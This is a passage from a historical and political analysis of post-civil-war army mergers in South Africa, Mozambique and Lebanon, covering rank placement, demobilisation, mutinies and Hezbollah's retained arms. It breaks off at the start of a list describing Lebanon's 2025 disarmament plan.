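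The fighters then waited in the camps, often for months. The SADF could supply 2,000 of the 16,000 beds that the camps needed, although a few years earlier it had been taking in up to 20,000 white conscripts at a time. Personnel files disappeared. The food made people ill, and some suspected that SADF officers were poisoning them. In 1994 most of the roughly 6,800 MK members in the camps walked out over pay, living conditions, racism and delays. Most soon returned, but more than 2,200 left in a second walkout. Mandela told them to leave the army or come back and face a court martial, and most came back.

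Some of the men from Wallmannsthal marched to the Union Buildings in Pretoria, the seat of government, to complain to a president from their own movement. Zimbabwe's guerrillas at Entumbane had similar grievances, but ZIPRA's men had no comparable leader to appeal to, and the guerrillas there ended up shooting at each other.

A Placement Board decided each recruit's rank and service branch. It had members from MK, APLA, the SADF, the homeland armies and BMATT, and it considered schooling, experience, age and seniority in the guerrilla force. The ANC had ranked Mbatha as a lieutenant colonel, but the board made him a major because he was 26, and told him that all SADF majors were 35 or older. He argued so much that they sent him out of the interview three times.

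The boards had some grounds for lowering ranks. MK gave rank partly for a person's standing in the movement, whereas the SADF looked for formal qualifications and command experience. In an example Higgs gives, MK considered someone a lieutenant colonel, fit to command perhaps 600 soldiers, while the old forces considered the same person a lieutenant, fit to command 30. The two sides would often settle on major.

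Candidates soon learned to claim higher ranks than they hoped to receive. According to Mbatha, those who wanted to become majors claimed to be full colonels, two ranks higher. Reich remembered many people arriving and claiming to be generals. Each inflated claim gave the boards another reason to discount the next one, so candidates who were honest, or who came before the trick was widely known, probably lost out. Few appealed, because an appeal meant going back to Wallmannsthal.

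In late 2000 the Defence Department began looking for people whom the first boards had treated unfairly. It reviewed 2,015 former guerrillas and raised the ranks of 384, or 19 percent. Among those 384, 106 corporals, sergeants and warrant officers became officers. The rate across all former guerrillas may have been lower, because the review concentrated on the early intakes, when the boards had the least experience.

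Bridging training followed the board. White instructors from the SADF taught the courses, sometimes in Afrikaans, which many trainees understood poorly. Some trainees said they never saw their marked papers and that in some courses everybody failed. Anyone who failed a course twice was supposed to leave, but Masondo said the army usually lowered the person's rank instead.

The process took far longer than the planners had expected. Peace Accords Matrix's *Military Reform* records that the army had appointed about 10,500 former guerrillas by June 1995, more than a year after the election. New intakes were still arriving three years later, and Cilliers (1998) complained in *Continuity in Change* that they clogged the training system and often delayed normal promotions. Parliament closed the process at the end of 2002.

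### Was BMATT a fair referee?

The rival forces had chosen BMATT together. Higgs reports that the SADF side accepted it because Britain was a Western power, and that MK had formed a good impression of its teams in neighbouring countries. An earlier plan for a mixed team from NATO and African states had seemed too cumbersome. BMATT checked training standards, sat on the boards and settled disputes. The analyst Le Roux, quoted in the thesis, gives it much of the credit for the merger's reputation for fairness.

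Colonel Lucas Sigela, a former APLA commander, thought BMATT protected the SADF at the guerrillas' expense. Mbatha complained instead that BMATT had no disputes to settle, because MK's people did not know what a conventional army required and so could not challenge the SADF's judgements.

Mbatha's point is more persuasive. The interim constitution required the SANDF to train its members to international standards, and BMATT's job was to apply them. Even if BMATT did so with complete fairness, the SADF would have an advantage because it already trained in roughly that way. BMATT had been willing to give up military quality for political balance in Zimbabwe, but South Africa's constitution left it less room to do this.

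There is also some evidence against Sigela's charge. When MK's rankings clashed with the SADF's criteria, BMATT suggested an extra committee to assess the guerrillas before they faced the board. Before the killings of 1999, it also warned the Defence Ministry that attitudes towards former guerrillas were hardening at an infantry battalion in Bloemfontein.

### The case for calling it absorption

Many former guerrillas say they were absorbed into the SADF, and much of the evidence supports them. SADF soldiers kept their posts, ranks and old service numbers. Newcomers received numbers beginning with 94 or 96, so commanders could tell who had come from elsewhere. The SADF's curriculum and disciplinary code stayed in force.

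The South African government's *White Paper on National Defence for the Republic of South Africa* (1996) promised education and training to international standards for all members. In practice the army only checked the files of SADF soldiers and informed them by letter that they now belonged to the SANDF. Masondo said the army introduced this check because some SADF members were behaving as if they were absorbing the other forces.

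The former guerrillas also had less job security. In April 1996, 84 percent of them were on short-term contracts, which the army could allow to lapse. Even the homeland soldiers, whom the army accepted as fully qualified, mostly ended up in junior positions. Mosiuoa Lekota, who became defence minister in 1999, said that the old SADF had "remained in place exactly as it was", though he did not think anyone had acted in bad faith.

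Masondo disliked the word absorption and told audiences that he was too big to swallow. He argued that South Africa could not dissolve its army and start again in 1994, when political violence was severe and the white far right was threatening the transition. Leaving SADF soldiers in their jobs also kept them under orders and away from anyone who might want to recruit them. These are good reasons for choosing absorption, but they don't show that the process was anything else.

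The SADF did lose control of the army. The first defence minister, Joe Modise, had commanded MK, and Nyanda took over from Meiring as chief of the SANDF in 1998. According to Higgs, Africans rose from 38 percent of the defence establishment in April 1994 to 56 percent in May 1997, while whites fell from 45 percent to 31 percent. The middle ranks changed more slowly. Cilliers found in 1998 that whites still held a disproportionate share of every rank group above lance corporal.

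The SADF's veterans became a smaller part of the army over time. A committee overseeing the merger found that the army had put people with long guerrilla service on short contracts, but by October 2001 only 4 percent of former guerrillas were still on such contracts. By November 2004, 55 percent of the SADF's members had left, many with severance packages that favoured long service. Those who stayed made up half of an army of 74,709, and former guerrillas made up 18 percent. The ANC could rely on promotions, retirements and new recruits to change the army's makeup, whereas Mugabe had built a party brigade outside his country's merged army.

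### The Tempe killings

On 16 September 1999 Lieutenant Sibusiso Madubela, a former APLA fighter, drew a rifle at the Tempe base near Bloemfontein and killed seven white soldiers and a white civilian woman. He spared the black soldiers he met, sometimes pushing them out of the way, before other soldiers shot him dead. Four weeks earlier he had told a class of twenty students that he no longer hated whites. The army had stopped his pay because he had stayed away too long after his father's funeral.

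Lekota and the army's commanders at first denied that racial tension had caused the killings. Lekota then appointed a Ministerial Committee of Inquiry under Bethuel Setai, whose members included a retired chief of the SADF. In its final report, in 2001, the committee reached no firm conclusion about whether Madubela's motive was race or his pay and other personal troubles. But it wrote that racism "undoubtedly does exist" in the army as a whole, and that a similar shooting could happen at many other bases. By then, black soldiers had also shot white colleagues at Phalaborwa and Simon's Town.

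The committee traced most of the trouble to ordinary units in which white officers commanded black troops. Former guerrillas told it about low ranks and promises of promotion that were not kept. Some had waited so long for a place on a course that they were too old to take it. Thousands of soldiers had no confirmed post and expected to lose their jobs in a country with very high unemployment.

Military habits clashed as well. Guerrillas had served in small groups where they could argue with their commander, but officers of the old army took such arguing for insubordination. A retired SADF general told Higgs he was shocked to hear private soldiers cross-examine Nyanda about his decisions, although he later saw the practice as a useful safety valve.

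The committee heard its witnesses in private, without oaths or cross-examination. Most were low-ranking black soldiers. Few senior whites came forward, and those who did said their colleagues feared losing their jobs if they seemed to oppose change. The report is therefore good evidence of what black soldiers believed and resented, but weaker evidence of how common each abuse was.

Tempe is a reason not to judge a merger only by whether the army holds together. No part of the army broke away after the killings, and no party went back to war, even though a former APLA leader urged the crowd at Madubela's funeral to copy him. But by February 2001 more than 8,000 members of the SANDF were awaiting court martial.

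### Why the old enemies did not fight again

The merger probably contributed less to peace than the election result and the guarantees to the old army. Turner (2015), in *Working with the Enemy*, warns against treating the merger and the transition to democracy as one process. It helps to ask separately why the SADF, MK and APLA each stayed out of a new war.

The SADF had the strongest reason to fight early. It was far more powerful than its opponents, but the election was about to put them in charge of the state. In Fearon's model, a side in this position may attack at once. Some officers were rumoured to be considering a mutiny or a coup. President F. W. de Klerk had already forced out 23 officers in 1992. Retired SADF members told Higgs that Mandela's conciliatory tone did much to dissuade them from armed resistance.

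The wider constitutional deal also protected these soldiers. The sunset clauses, as negotiators called them, let everyone in government service keep their jobs, and the interim constitution extended this to the armed forces. People who had committed political crimes could get amnesty by confessing fully. Turner argues that the ANC's strategy of making concessions while it was weak kept the old forces from mutinying.

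None of these protections required the army to admit any guerrillas. The merger reassured the SADF because so little changed. Its members kept a large stake in the security forces even as their side lost political power, whereas in Zimbabwe ZIPRA's side lost the election and then its army as well. But the ANC could hardly have left its own fighters outside an army that had recently been hunting them. Admitting them probably made it easier for the ANC to accept its other promises to the SADF.

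MK had much less reason to go back to war, because its movement had won the election. Roughly half of the listed guerrillas never served in the new army. The thesis also finds that most former MK and APLA fighters had failed to establish themselves in the civilian economy. If army posts had kept guerrillas peaceful, those without posts should have been the most likely to rebel, but they did not rebel. The comparison is imperfect, since some of the listed people without posts had never been fighters.

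APLA is a harder test. Its commander had declared 1993 the "Year of the Storm". That October the SADF raided a supposed APLA base in Umtata and killed five sleeping youths, two of them aged twelve, according to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission (TRC). The PAC then won only 1.25 percent of the vote, so a place in the army was one of the few things APLA's fighters gained from the settlement. The government had to amend the interim constitution to let them in, because APLA had not qualified for the merger under the original terms. About 65 percent of APLA's registered fighters joined, compared with 46 percent of MK's.

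This is the best evidence that the merger itself drew armed people into the peace, though it is fairly thin. APLA was small and may not have been able to fight for long. Sigela said its members had no choice but to join because they could not go against the will of the majority, which again suggests that the election mattered more than the merger.

The Inkatha Freedom Party got even less from the merger. Supporters of this mainly Zulu party had fought ANC supporters in some of the worst violence of the early 1990s. The party entered the 1994 election at the last moment and won 43 seats. The government did not decide to admit members of the party's KwaZulu force until February 1996, and about 2,000 of them joined as new recruits at the lowest rank and pay.

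## Mozambique, where few soldiers joined the new army

The 1992 peace agreement in neighbouring Mozambique reserved half of a new army for the rebels South Africa had backed, a better promise on paper than either ZIPRA or MK got. Most of the rebels declined and went home, and the country still stayed largely at peace for about twenty years.

Frelimo, the movement that won independence from Portugal in 1975, governed as a Marxist-Leninist party. From 1977 it fought Renamo, the Mozambican National Resistance. According to the UK government's *Mozambique case study*, Renamo's foreign sponsors, Rhodesia and later South Africa, wanted to weaken the government without overthrowing it. Berman (1996), in *Managing Arms in Peace Processes*, reports that Renamo had at most 500 fighters when South Africa took it over in 1980 and about 20,000 by the end of the war. It recruited many of them by terror,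 and forced some children to kill their parents so that they would not dare run home. Regalia (2017) cites an estimate of nearly one million deaths in the war.

### Half an army each

President Joaquim Chissano and Renamo's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, signed the General Peace Agreement in Rome on 4 October 1992. It provided for new armed forces of 30,000 volunteers. The army would take 24,000 of them, the air force 4,000 and the navy the other 2,000. Each side would supply half of each service. Renamo had neither aircraft nor ships, but it had to find 3,000 people for the air force and navy. A Frelimo member of parliament later complained that the air force had taken in people who couldn't even fly paper aeroplanes.

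The army's size was one of the last points the negotiators settled. The government wanted 50,000 troops and Renamo wanted 15,000. Berman mentions the theory that a large army would force Renamo to register its fighters to fill its half, leaving fewer to hide. Malache, Macaringue and Borges Coelho (2005), in *Profound transformations and regional conflagrations*, add that a small army may have appealed to Renamo because it would reduce the government's military power. Both sides seem to have been considering the possibility of another war.

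A joint commission drew up the new army's rules and selection criteria and proposed its commanders. Tobias Dai led the government's side and Mateus Ngonyamo led Renamo's. Portugal, France and Britain also had seats, and the United Nations coordinated the work. According to Peace Accords Matrix, the commission took until 14 August 1993 to agree on a timetable and a command structure. Three days later 100 officers, 50 from each side, began a sixteen-week course at Nyanga in Zimbabwe to learn to train the infantry battalions, and the commission expected another 540 soldiers to follow them. The Renamo officers were studying in a country whose troops had guarded one of the Mozambican government's transport corridors until that April.

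The new army had two top commanders, one from each side. Malache and colleagues call this a very odd compromise with potentially great risks. But it gave Renamo an equal say in the high command, which ZIPRA never had.

The UN mission was the outside guarantor. It was authorised to deploy more than 7,300 troops, most of whom guarded the main transport routes, while small teams of unarmed observers monitored 49 assembly areas. Angola had gone back to war only weeks after the Rome signing, and the UN was determined to avoid a repeat. Its envoy, Aldo Ajello, announced that there would be no election until the two armies had demobilised. Dhlakama had assured a UN official in Rome that "he was not a Savimbi". The UN was still there during the merger, unlike the Commonwealth's monitors in Zimbabwe.

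### Neither side would go first

The agreement allowed six months for the whole demobilisation. The UN declared the first six assembly areas open in June 1993, but no troops arrived until December.

Ajello told Berman that neither side wanted to demobilise. Until October 1993 most of the delay came from Renamo, whose leaders thought that once their fighters left the bush, the government would stop fearing them and might abandon the agreement. This is almost exactly the commitment problem Fearon and Walter describe. The UN dealt with it partly by promising Dhlakama, in public and in private, that it would not endorse an unfair election. It also strengthened a trust fund that paid for Renamo to become a political party.

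Once Renamo began to cooperate, the government started to stall. Some officials hoped to hold the election without the UN. Demobilisation finally began in March 1994, and by 22 April the government had released 14,306 soldiers and Renamo only 561, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Demobilization*. Chissano suspended the government's releases on 5 May because of the imbalance and resumed them six days later.

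The plan for the new army made these delays worse. The UN could not send anyone home until it had lists showing who would leave and who would join the army. But each side had to find 15,000 recruits, and each could see from its own camps that it would fall short. An honest list would make a side look weak or uncommitted, so both held their lists back. Soldiers who should have spent about three weeks in an assembly area spent months there. They rioted over food, pay and the waiting, staging twenty violent protests between January and April 1994 alone. The delay probably made the army still harder to fill, because months in the camps gave soldiers an unpleasant reminder of military life.

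Berman proposes demobilising everyone first and then inviting volunteers. This would have avoided much of the trouble in the camps, but both sides would have had to disband before either knew its share of the new army. Renamo was unlikely to agree to that in 1992.

### Why the soldiers went home

When they registered, all soldiers stated on a form whether they wanted to join the new army, and fewer than 10 percent said yes. The final figures, which Berman derives from UN records, show how far the merger fell short.

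| | Government | Renamo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the new army | 15,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Registered with the UN | 66,922 | 24,648 | 91,570 |
| Returned to civilian life | 57,281 | 20,519 | 77,800 |
| Joined the new army | 8,691 | 3,662 | 12,353 |
| Went missing | 950 | 467 | 1,417 |

Counts from around the October 1994 election are lower. The army's six battalions had 8,281 troops in September, and the UN's final report in December gave a total of 11,579. By either count, well over half the places were empty. Renamo filled less than a quarter of its half of the places, so former government soldiers made up about 70 percent of an army that was supposed to be evenly split.

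Money was one reason to leave. The government owed every departing soldier six months' pay, and foreign donors added another eighteen months' because they feared that unemployed fighters would disrupt the election. Those who stayed in the army gave up these payments and, according to Berman, received only new clothes.

However, the new army also paid fairly well by local standards. A private would earn about 80,000 meticais a month, roughly $16, according to SARDC's *TRAINING OF MOZAMBICAN TROOPS TO START*. This was nearly three times what the old government army had paid. If the payments for leaving were based on the old army's pay, two years of them equaled only eight or nine months of the new wage. A soldier who expected the state to pay him regularly for several years would have earned more by staying.

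Few soldiers had reason to expect the army to pay them reliably. In June 1994 about a thousand government commandos near Maputo, the capital, mutinied because they were owed 24 months' wages. Malache and colleagues describe one battalion in the far west that had shrunk to forty men, who wore civilian clothes and lived by fishing, gardening and petty trade. The money donors offered to soldiers who left, paid out at a bank near home, must have seemed much safer than wages promised by the defence ministry.

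Many soldiers had also never chosen to serve, as the government had conscripted its men and Renamo had abducted many of its fighters. In the spring of 1992, before the peace agreement, Swiss advisers helped survey about 16,000 government soldiers due for release. Some 97 percent wanted to go back to a district where they had family or friends, and about half planned to farm or fish. The donors' offer of eighteen months' pay came later, so it cannot explain why they wanted to go home.

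Some of those who joined were not volunteers. In the assembly areas, about 10 percent of Renamo's fighters and 5 or 6 percent of the government's had said on the form that they wanted to join, but 17 percent of those registered there for Renamo and 9 percent for the government ended up in the army. A few may have changed their minds, but Berman found that both sides had put unwilling men on their lists, since no rule obliged them to respect a soldier's answer. Ton Pardoel, who ran the UN unit in charge of demobilisation, estimated that up to 2,000 recruits deserted on the way to training or soon after arriving.

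Training started late. Portugal, France and Britain had promised instructors in February 1993, but took no concrete steps until a year later. Equipment also arrived late, and there was often nowhere to house the battalions when they finished their courses. So even with many more volunteers, the army would probably not have had 30,000 trained soldiers by October.

### The end of the joint command

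Chissano won the presidency with 53.3 percent of the vote to Dhlakama's 33.7 percent. The parliamentary vote was closer, and Frelimo took 129 of the 250 seats. Renamo accepted its defeat after last-minute threats to withdraw. By the end of the year, the UN troops were leaving.

Soldiers of the new army mutinied several times around the country, including near the military hospital in Maputo on 16 March 1995. Peace Accords Matrix reports that Chissano did not think the mutinies were politically motivated. He blamed a lack of civic education, and proposed stricter discipline and an end to the joint command. He said he wanted to make the change without causing panic, because the army combined two forces that had fought each other.

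If Chissano was right about the motives, Mozambique's new army had held together better than Zimbabwe's did at Entumbane. But he also had an interest in treating the mutinies as a problem of discipline, because he could then present the removal of Renamo's equal say in the high command as good management. It may also have been good management, since having two commanders probably did make it harder to discipline anyone.

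The army soon had a single chief of staff. Renamo kept its equality at the top only until the government was securely elected and the guarantor had left, which is broadly consistent with Johnson's argument about senior posts. Renamo did not go back to war over the loss.

Even half of this army might not have been worth much, since a share in an army protects a party only if the army can use force. When floods killed more than 600 people in 2000, Mozambique's air force had one working helicopter. Malache and colleagues describe troops who mostly stayed in their barracks because they lacked equipment and a clear role, and note that everyone still knew which soldiers came from Frelimo and which from Renamo. The army's weakness probably also reassured Renamo for a while, because the government could not easily use it to crush them.

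### The men Dhlakama kept

Renamo never disarmed completely. Its 24,648 registered fighters handed in 17,468 weapons, mostly in poor condition, and UN staff suspected both sides of holding back the better ones. Late in 1994 inspectors visited 744 sites and found another 46,193 weapons, but they ran out of time and could not get into some other sites. Chatham House, a British research institute, calls the neglect of disarmament a missed opportunity.

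Dhlakama also kept a personal guard. After a gun battle between the guards and the police, a police spokesman complained that about 150 armed former rebels were protecting Dhlakama's house at Maringue. He said the 1992 agreement required them to disarm and join the army or the police, according to a report from the news agency IRIN carried by OODA Loop. Chissano's government once offered them police jobs and asked Renamo for a list of names. It never received one, and Dhlakama then announced that none of his men would join, according to The Zimbabwean. Dhlakama presumably did not want his guards to take orders from the government, as they would have in the police.

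By 2013 Dhlakama was living with some 300 armed men at Satungira, an old guerrilla stronghold in the mountains of central Mozambique. On 21 October the army stormed the camp, but he escaped. SAnews' *Mozambique opposition ends peace deal* (2013) reports that Renamo declared the 1992 peace agreement over, while the army said Renamo's men had fired first. A ceasefire followed in 2014, but the two sides clashed again.

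Complaints about the army were part of this quarrel but do not seem to have started it. In the months before the attack, Renamo threatened to boycott local elections unless the government changed the electoral law. Polity's *Mozambique a narrative of renewed tensions and implications* (2013) describes seats on the election commission as a particular point of dispute, alongside demands about the military and the country's mineral wealth.

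The army became a more prominent issue once the two sides were negotiating an end to the fighting. In May 2014 the talks were deadlocked over Renamo's demand for parity in the army and the other security forces. *Mozambique's RENAMO Conducts Low-Level Insurgency While Running for Election* quotes Dhlakama appealing to the fifty-fifty rule of 1992 and asking how he could hand his own guards' weapons to another party.

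Club of Mozambique, a news site, argues that in 1994 the new army was open to every Renamo fighter who wanted to enlist. This is mostly fair for ordinary soldiers. Renamo left more than 11,000 of its places empty, and by September 1994 the new army had turned away only 470 people from both sides combined, for poor health or for wearing a rank they did not hold. But the argument does not apply to the high command, where Renamo had parity but later lost it.

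### The 2019 accord and the last base

In August 2019 President Filipe Nyusi and Ossufo Momade, who had succeeded Dhlakama as Renamo's leader, signed the Maputo Accord. Army appointments earlier that year had helped prepare for the accord. Three Renamo commanders received leading positions in January and eleven more officers did in February, according to Chatham House, which describes some of the new senior posts as symbolic. In July Renamo proposed ten officers for the police, after the government had rejected an earlier list because it included people who had already retired or been demobilised from the army.

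The accord mainly offered ordinary fighters a way home. The first of them left their bases in June 2020, and just over half had left by July 2021 (United Nations, 2021). Renamo delayed the closure of the last base, at Vunduzi, over pensions for its former guerrillas. It relented after Nyusi promised to include them in a state pension scheme, though he warned, according to Mozambique Insights, that the money would not come immediately. The base closed on 15 June 2023. *Statement from the Personal Envoy of the United Nations Secretary-General for Mozambique* (Manzoni, 2023) gives the final count as 16 bases and 5,221 fighters.

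That is more people than Renamo had put into the new army in 1994, and many times the number who guarded Dhlakama's house. Renamo may have hidden a large reserve, or men it had sent home in 1994 may have come back when the fighting resumed. The prospect of benefits may also have lengthened the list, as it did in South Africa.

In 2026 the most visible dispute involving former Renamo fighters is with their own party. allAfrica's *Mozambique* (2026), a news report from 23 October, describes opponents of Momade occupying Renamo offices across the country for many months. Demobilised guerrillas have joined the demands for his resignation. They accuse the leadership of persecuting and murdering its critics, a charge that Mozambicans more often make against Frelimo. Many blame Momade for Renamo's fall from 60 seats to 28 in the October 2024 election. Renamo has now expelled António Muchanga, the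 former member of parliament who campaigned alongside the guerrillas. Momade says he will not stand again, but the party won't choose a new leader until the second half of 2027.

### Would a fuller merger have kept the peace?

The merged army contributed little to the long peace after 1992. Only 13 percent of the registered fighters joined it, so it cannot have kept many of them from violence by employing them. Renamo had fewer than 4,000 soldiers in the new army, which could barely move, and held an equal share of the command for only months.

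Other factors also helped keep the peace. The end of the Cold War and of apartheid removed the outside interests that had fueled the war, and by 1992 neither side could win it. The combatants were exhausted and were paid for two years to stay at home. Renamo's leaders got money, seats in parliament and a reasonable hope of winning a later election. Working out how much each factor mattered requires comparing many civil wars, because their effects cannot be separated in a single country.

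Renamo still had means of resistance during those twenty years, including guards, hidden weapons and thousands of veterans in the countryside who might have answered a call to fight. A former rebel group can be able to punish a broken promise without having its soldiers in the national army. Mozambique is therefore weak evidence against commitment theory, though it is good evidence that peace can last without much of a merger.

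The men who fought in 2013 had stayed outside the army, and their leader demanded army posts as one of his conditions for stopping. This is some evidence that the unfinished merger led to the later fighting, but the timing does not fit well. The shortage of recruits was obvious in 1994 and the joint command ended soon after the 1995 mutinies, yet large-scale fighting did not return for eighteen years.

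Renamo's electoral prospects changed much more in those years. A commentary in allAfrica's *Mozambique* (2026) alleges that officials altered the results in 1999, when Dhlakama seemed to be winning, and that every election since has involved some manipulation. Armed men are more useful to a party that no longer expects to win power through elections. By 2013, coal and offshore gas had also made power in Maputo more valuable.

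Filling all 15,000 of Renamo's places would probably have made a new rebellion smaller, because more Renamo veterans would have had a wage to lose. It would not have removed Dhlakama's guard, since he refused the government's offer of state jobs for those men. Giving Renamo an equal share of the high command beyond the first election might have done more, and would have cost the government far less than paying another 18,000 soldiers.

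## Lebanon, where one militia stayed outside the rebuilt army

Lebanon's army took in even fewer former rebels than Mozambique's. The civil war of 1975 to 1990 had split the army itself, so the merger mostly reunited the old army, and only about 3,075 militiamen joined it. The main militias each drew on one religious community. The government disbanded them in 1991 but exempted Hezbollah, a Shia movement backed by Iran, and in December 2026 it is still trying to disarm Hezbollah.

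### How the army came apart

Lebanon divides its highest offices by religion, and the president and the army commander are both Maronites, members of the largest Christian community. In the late 1960s, its leaders disagreed about whether the army should restrain the Palestinian fighters based there. President Charles Helou opposed their armed presence, while the Sunni prime minister, Rachid Karami, supported it. In April 1969, clashes between demonstrators and the security forces killed eleven people, and Karami resigned. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Lebanon’s Army in Limbo*, which draws on interviews with officers, argues that the army lacked a clear mandate because of this quarrel and gradually disintegrated once the civil war began.

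Few soldiers deserted at first. After eight months of war, 5 percent of the army had deserted, compared with 24 percent of the police. Then in January 1976, Ahmad al-Khatib, a young Sunni second lieutenant, and several other officers formed the breakaway Arab Lebanon Army, which about 3,000 soldiers joined.

Soldiers also left when their commanders ordered them to fight their own community's militia. In September 1983 Druze soldiers deserted as the army's 8th Brigade fought Druze militias in the mountains. In February 1984 Nabih Berri, who led the Shia militia Amal, told Shia soldiers to join Amal rather than obey orders to bomb the areas of Beirut it controlled, and many did. Picard reports in *The Demobilization of the Lebanese Militias* that the mainly Shia Sixth Brigade, about 2,000 men, sided with Amal. Christian soldiers stationed in West Beirut then crossed to East Beirut. These departures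 ended the rebuilding of the army, which had been under way for a year.

By 1989 Lebanon had two armies. Peace Accords Matrix puts their combined strength at 42,000 soldiers, of whom General Michel Aoun commanded about 20,000, mainly Christians. Most of the rest were Muslims.

### What Taif required

In October 1989, Lebanese members of parliament meeting in Taif, Saudi Arabia, adopted an agreement to end the war. The army was to extend the state's authority over the whole country with the help of Syrian troops, who had been in Lebanon since 1976. All the militias were to disarm at the same time, so that none would be defenceless while its rivals still had guns.

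A new president, Elias Hrawi, dismissed Aoun and appointed Emile Lahoud to command the army, but Aoun refused to go. In January 1990 Aoun attacked the Lebanese Forces, the largest Christian militia, in the name of restoring the state's authority, and Christians fought each other for months. In October Hrawi invited Syrian troops to help remove Aoun, who took refuge in the French embassy.

On 28 March 1991 the cabinet ordered the militias to disband and gave them until the end of April to hand over their heavy weapons. The main militias had fought for fifteen years, and nobody had defeated them. Hrawi said he would enforce the deadline with Syrian help if necessary, according to L'Orient Today.

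### From 36,000 names to 3,075 soldiers

The three largest militias gave the government lists of members who wanted state jobs.

| Militia | Community and leader | Names listed by April 1991 | Joined the army or other regular forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanese Forces | Christian, Samir Geagea | 18,500 | A few hundred |
| Amal | Shia, Nabih Berri | 10,200 | No separate count |
| Progressive Socialist Party (PSP) | Druze, Walid Joumblatt | 8,500 | About 1,300 |
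| Total | | 37,200 | About 6,000, including smaller militias |

The lists probably exaggerated the number of fighters, as similar lists did in South Africa. Picard cites estimates that all the militias together never had more than 20,000 to 30,000 permanent members at once. Some of those listed were civilian staff, which explains part of the gap. Other counts of the lists differ by thousands.

The government proposed to take in 16,000 people, half of them Christian and half Muslim. A law passed in June 1991 provided for 6,000 in a first phase, but no second phase followed. Picard estimates that about 6,000 had joined the regular forces by October 1993, 5,000 of them Muslims. Many of the 6,000 went to the police, customs and similar services. The Arab Reform Initiative puts the number who joined the army itself at nearly 3,075, while Picard puts it at about 4,000. On either count, former militiamen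 were a small minority of the new army.

The army had little room for more men. It had ten working brigades, enough for 25,000 to 30,000 men, and it also had to take back the soldiers who had followed Aoun. Some officers doubted that militiamen could give up their old loyalties and wanted to find them civilian jobs, such as posts with town councils. Another proposal would have put them in a temporary force and admitted only those who did well to the army. The cabinet overruled the doubters and let every former militiaman apply, but the army decided whom to accept.

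Even the 3,075 may overstate how many outsiders joined. Much of Amal's fighting strength had come from the army's Sixth Brigade, so some of its militiamen were soldiers returning to the army. Amal also found public posts for clients who had never really fought. Joining was harder for the PSP's officers, who had to sit the military academy's entrance examination and then study for one to three more years. About 50 applied, some with Soviet training, and those who agreed to these terms took up their commands in 1994.

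### Damj, or mixing the brigades

The larger task was to merge soldiers who had never formally left the army, a process the Lebanese call *damj* (fusion). When the war ended, most brigades drew mainly on one community and sympathised with its militia. Lahoud moved battalions between brigades and transferred their officers. He did this with the Tenth and Eleventh Brigades, which had faced each other across a front line at Souq el-Gharb, and he sent the Sixth Brigade to the mainly Christian east of Beirut. He also offered early retirement to officers who had worked too closely with a militia or with Aoun, although some of Aoun's most loyal officers ended up in Lahoud's headquarters.

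The government brought back a year of compulsory military service, partly in the hope that young men from different communities would get used to each other. By 1998 the army had 65,000 members and twelve brigades.

Damj was meant to prevent a repeat of 1984, when a whole brigade could change sides with its officers and weapons. A battalion drawn from several communities has no single militia to defect to. Bosnia and Herzegovina later chose ethnically separate units instead.

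The mixed units have held together far better than Zimbabwe's did at Entumbane. But Lahoud had an easier task than the British advisers did there. Most of his soldiers had trained in the same army and already shared its ranks and regulations, and he did not have thousands of armed guerrillas waiting in nearby camps. More than 30,000 Syrian troops were also in the country to discourage a mutiny.

### Why the Lebanese Forces stayed away

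The Lebanese Forces submitted the longest list but gained the least from it. They put forward 650 officers and asked the army to take some of their units whole (bloc integration) and to stay organised by region and religion. Lahoud was breaking up the army's regional and sectarian units, and could hardly create new ones for the militia that had fought part of the army the year before.

The militia's members could now join the army only as individuals. Picard stresses that the army screened applicants and sent unwelcome ones to barracks far from home. Of the few hundred men it accepted, 50 soon left. The Arab Reform Initiative puts more weight on the militia's own members, most of whom never turned up, and reports that only two of its officers joined. The two accounts are broadly compatible. A Christian fighter would have been alone in a mixed unit under a government that depended on Syria,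 and he had good reason to expect a short career.

The Lebanese Forces sold some of their arsenal abroad, including to fighters in the former Yugoslavia, and hid part of the rest in the mountains. In 1994 the government blamed the party for bombing a church and dissolved it, but the Lebanese Forces did not return to war, either then or after Syrian troops left in 2005. This counts against the theory that former enemies stay peaceful because they have a stake in the army. Fear of Syria may explain the party's restraint until 2005, but since then it has had to rely mainly on politics, and it now has ministers in the cabinet.

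### What Syria enforced

Syria met all of Barbara Walter's conditions for an outside guarantor. With Syrian help, the state took control of most of the country within months, and the militias shut their barracks and took down their roadblocks. Lebanese civilians could visit areas that had been closed to them for more than a decade. The Lebanese government almost certainly could not have done this alone in 1991.

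But Syria enforced the settlement it wanted. Amal and the PSP, which were on good terms with Damascus, returned heavy weapons to Syria instead of giving them to the Lebanese army, and the PSP sent the army only an inventory. Amal's leader, Berri, became speaker of parliament, and the PSP's leader, Joumblatt, became a minister. For these two parties, influence in the government probably mattered more than a few thousand places in the army. The Lebanese Forces needed a guarantor at least as much, but the available guarantor was Syria, their enemy.

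### Why Hezbollah kept its weapons

Taif's call to disarm the militias also covered Hezbollah, but the government exempted it by classing its fighters as a "resistance" to Israel, which still occupied part of the south. Palestinian factions kept arms on similar grounds. The South Lebanon Army, a militia paid by Israel, also stayed outside the process until it collapsed when Israel withdrew in 2000.

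The occupation gave Hezbollah a real argument for staying outside the army, since the Lebanese army could not fight Israel. Lahoud admitted in 1996 that his army was not ready to defend the border. Syria also benefited, because Hezbollah could put pressure on Israel without Syria having to fight. Iran paid for much of Hezbollah's campaign. In Picard's view, Hezbollah had neither the means nor the intention of defeating Israel, and its attacks served the interests of the states behind it.

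Hezbollah grew stronger while the other militias disbanded. In the 1990s it had 2,000 to 3,000 professional fighters and received new anti-tank missiles. It also won seats in parliament from 1992, gaining a share of political power while keeping its military power. Renamo's leader in Mozambique also had both, but his force was a few hundred guards.

The exemption outlasted its original reasons, as Hezbollah kept its weapons after Israel left in 2000 and Syria in 2005. Successive governments used the formula "the army, the people, the resistance", which let them avoid deciding who was responsible for defending the country. The army handled internal security while Hezbollah dealt with Israel. When the cabinet tried to dismantle Hezbollah's private telephone network in May 2008, the movement's supporters fought their opponents in the streets of Beirut.

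Some in the army had an interest in the arrangement too. According to the Arab Reform Initiative, Hezbollah dealt with the army through military intelligence, which gave no important posts to officers who opposed the movement. Some Christian officers also thought only Hezbollah could stand up to Israel.

### The plan to disarm Hezbollah

A war with Israel in 2024 badly weakened Hezbollah. In January 2025 parliament elected Joseph Aoun, the army's commander, as president, and he promised that only the state would bear arms. In August the cabinet adopted this as policy and told the army to draw up a plan. General Rodolphe Haykal, the new commander, presented it on 5 September. It had five stages:

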